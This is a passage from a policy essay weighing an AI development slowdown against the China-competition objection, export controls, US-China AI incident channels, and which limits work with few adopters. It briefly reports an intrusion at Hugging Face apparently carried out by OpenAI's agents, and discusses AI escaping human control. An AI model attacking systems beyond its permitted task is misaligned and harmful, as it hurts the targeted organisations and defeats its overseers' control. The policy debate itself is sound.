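Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, gives the usual objection in his title. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did.
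2. They would then take the lead.
3. The lead would give the Chinese government decisive power over other countries.
4. That government would use the power badly, or its developers would be more careless with AI.
5. This would be worse than the danger that slowing down is meant to reduce.

Nobody knows whether China would match an American slowdown, because no government has proposed one to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would refuse any deal that left it permanently in second place. That seems likely, but China could still accept a deal that set the same cap for everyone and allowed it to catch up.

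Whether Chinese developers would take the lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how severe it is. A two-year halt would almost certainly give them enough time to catch up and pass the current leaders. Three months at half speed would shorten the leaders' advantage by six weeks, and that advantage is probably several times longer.

Amodei accepts that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but calls Amodei's argument incomplete, because drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and the country with the best model might not have the best drones. Bauschard wants to know which capability the leader would have, whether the other side could counter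 it, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

These are good questions, but they matter less if automated research works as Amodei expects. A country whose AI was rapidly building better AI might turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, and might use that AI to design the factories as well. The danger of being second therefore depends on recursive self-improvement, which is also the main reason to slow down.

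Amodei also writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to accept that American companies are carefully preventing those risks. Chinese developers might well be even more careless, but their models could harm people everywhere, which is a reason to want China inside an agreement.

People disagree most about the comparison in the last premise. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that AI will remain an obedient tool of governments. If the leaders are likely to lose control of their own systems, they do not win by building them first. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely has more reason to fear China. The argument is therefore strong against a long halt by American companies alone, but weak against a slowdown that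 uses up only part of their lead.

### Amodei's answer: pacing with export controls

Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants to lengthen that lead. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. By November he was backing three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz identifies as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

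Anthropic had already published a paper in May on what competition with China might look like in 2028. It argued that Chinese developers stay close to American ones through loopholes in the chip controls and through distillation, and that closing off both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. By the arithmetic above, such a lead would give American companies the year or two that Amodei wants.

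New controls might lengthen the lead too late to help, because they do not remove the chips China already has, and Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of agents could exist within 6 to 12 months. Existing controls have also been evaded. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had got past them. This means that stricter enforcement could achieve a lot, but also that previous attempts at enforcement have failed.

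Export controls may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China, the last step of Amodei's own plan. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it would profit from restricting them.

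Salib instead wants the United States to be ready to threaten to hold China back, and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. Such a threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which gives China less to gain from a deal.

Some critics think Amodei exaggerates the danger from China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's beliefs on the subject to religious doctrine and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea that whoever builds AGI first wins, which it sees as part of the thinking behind the chip controls. Bauschard adds that a large American lead could itself be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned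 that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if they believed American companies were close to AGI.

Leavy thinks Amodei underestimates the danger from China, because a slowdown loses time that the United States needs. Mowshowitz supports the export-control bills and agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But he has a low opinion of Anthropic's safety standards, so in his view it would be a mistake to spend the extra months on the kind of testing that Anthropic already does.

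### What governments have agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

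The White House calls its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the term Trump prefers, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments planned the next exchange for November. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

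Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. Calls on the defence ministries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice, which is too slow for responding to an attack by AI agents. The two governments also have no shared definition of an AI incident.

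Even with a better hotline, a government could share only what it knew. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials could not have warned Beijing in time. They could still have explained afterwards that nobody had ordered the attack, which might matter a great deal if it had hit a power grid.

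In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that such dialogues last when officials meet regularly and keep to a narrow subject, and when both sides benefit. IFP would also use the U.S.-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Pacing needs that work, but a wider agenda makes the dialogue easier to derail. The safest course is probably to get the incident channel working first and leave verification to a separate group of technical experts.

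Chinese officials have spoken about control in general terms. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. A September commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cited the Hugging Face incident to argue for sustained communication, but acknowledged that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

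Chinese technical work gives more detail. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, including loss of control. The framework shows that Chinese researchers recognise the problem in much the same terms, but it does not commit developers to slowing down. None of the four Chinese companies in the American distillation warning has joined the pacing proposals.

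Britain has proposed something wider. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
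- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, but none of the guardrails limits how fast that may happen. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If those standards specify how well people must be able to monitor a model, they could serve as the test for a conditional limit. However, agreement among twenty governments will be slow, and Burnham has proposed no penalty for a country that signs and does nothing.

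### Which limits work with only a few members

Some safeguards help even if one company adopts them alone, while others fail as soon as one capable developer stays out.

| Limit | If only a few companies adopt it | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Containing and monitoring one's own models | Those companies' models escape less often | Nothing outsiders do, though outsiders' models can still escape |
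| Sharing incident reports | Members learn from one another's mistakes | Members that hide their worst incidents |
| Protecting models from theft and distillation | Followers lose some of what they copy | One leader with weak protection |
| Slowing automated research | Members gain time, up to the length of their lead | Followers that do not depend on the leaders |
| Capping capability | No model exceeds the cap until an outsider reaches it | The first outsider to pass it |
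| Withholding the weights of dangerous models | Little, unless every developer at that level agrees | A single open release |

A cap is useful even if only the leading companies adopt it, because at first only they can exceed it. But if followers can advance without copying the leaders, open-weight models could reach the same level in about four months, and people could then run them without the members' monitoring. The members would do better to spend those months on defences that protect everyone, such as repairing widely used software, than on safeguards for their own products alone.

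The members would also need to decide in advance what happens when an outsider reaches the cap. If the cap lapsed, they would resume racing, having lost their lead. If it stayed where it was, they would fall behind a developer that had accepted no limits. A cap that rose in small steps, each with its own safety test, would let the members keep pace with the outsider for as long as their safeguards worked. If the safeguards failed, they would have to choose between stopping and competing, unless governments could stop the outsider too.
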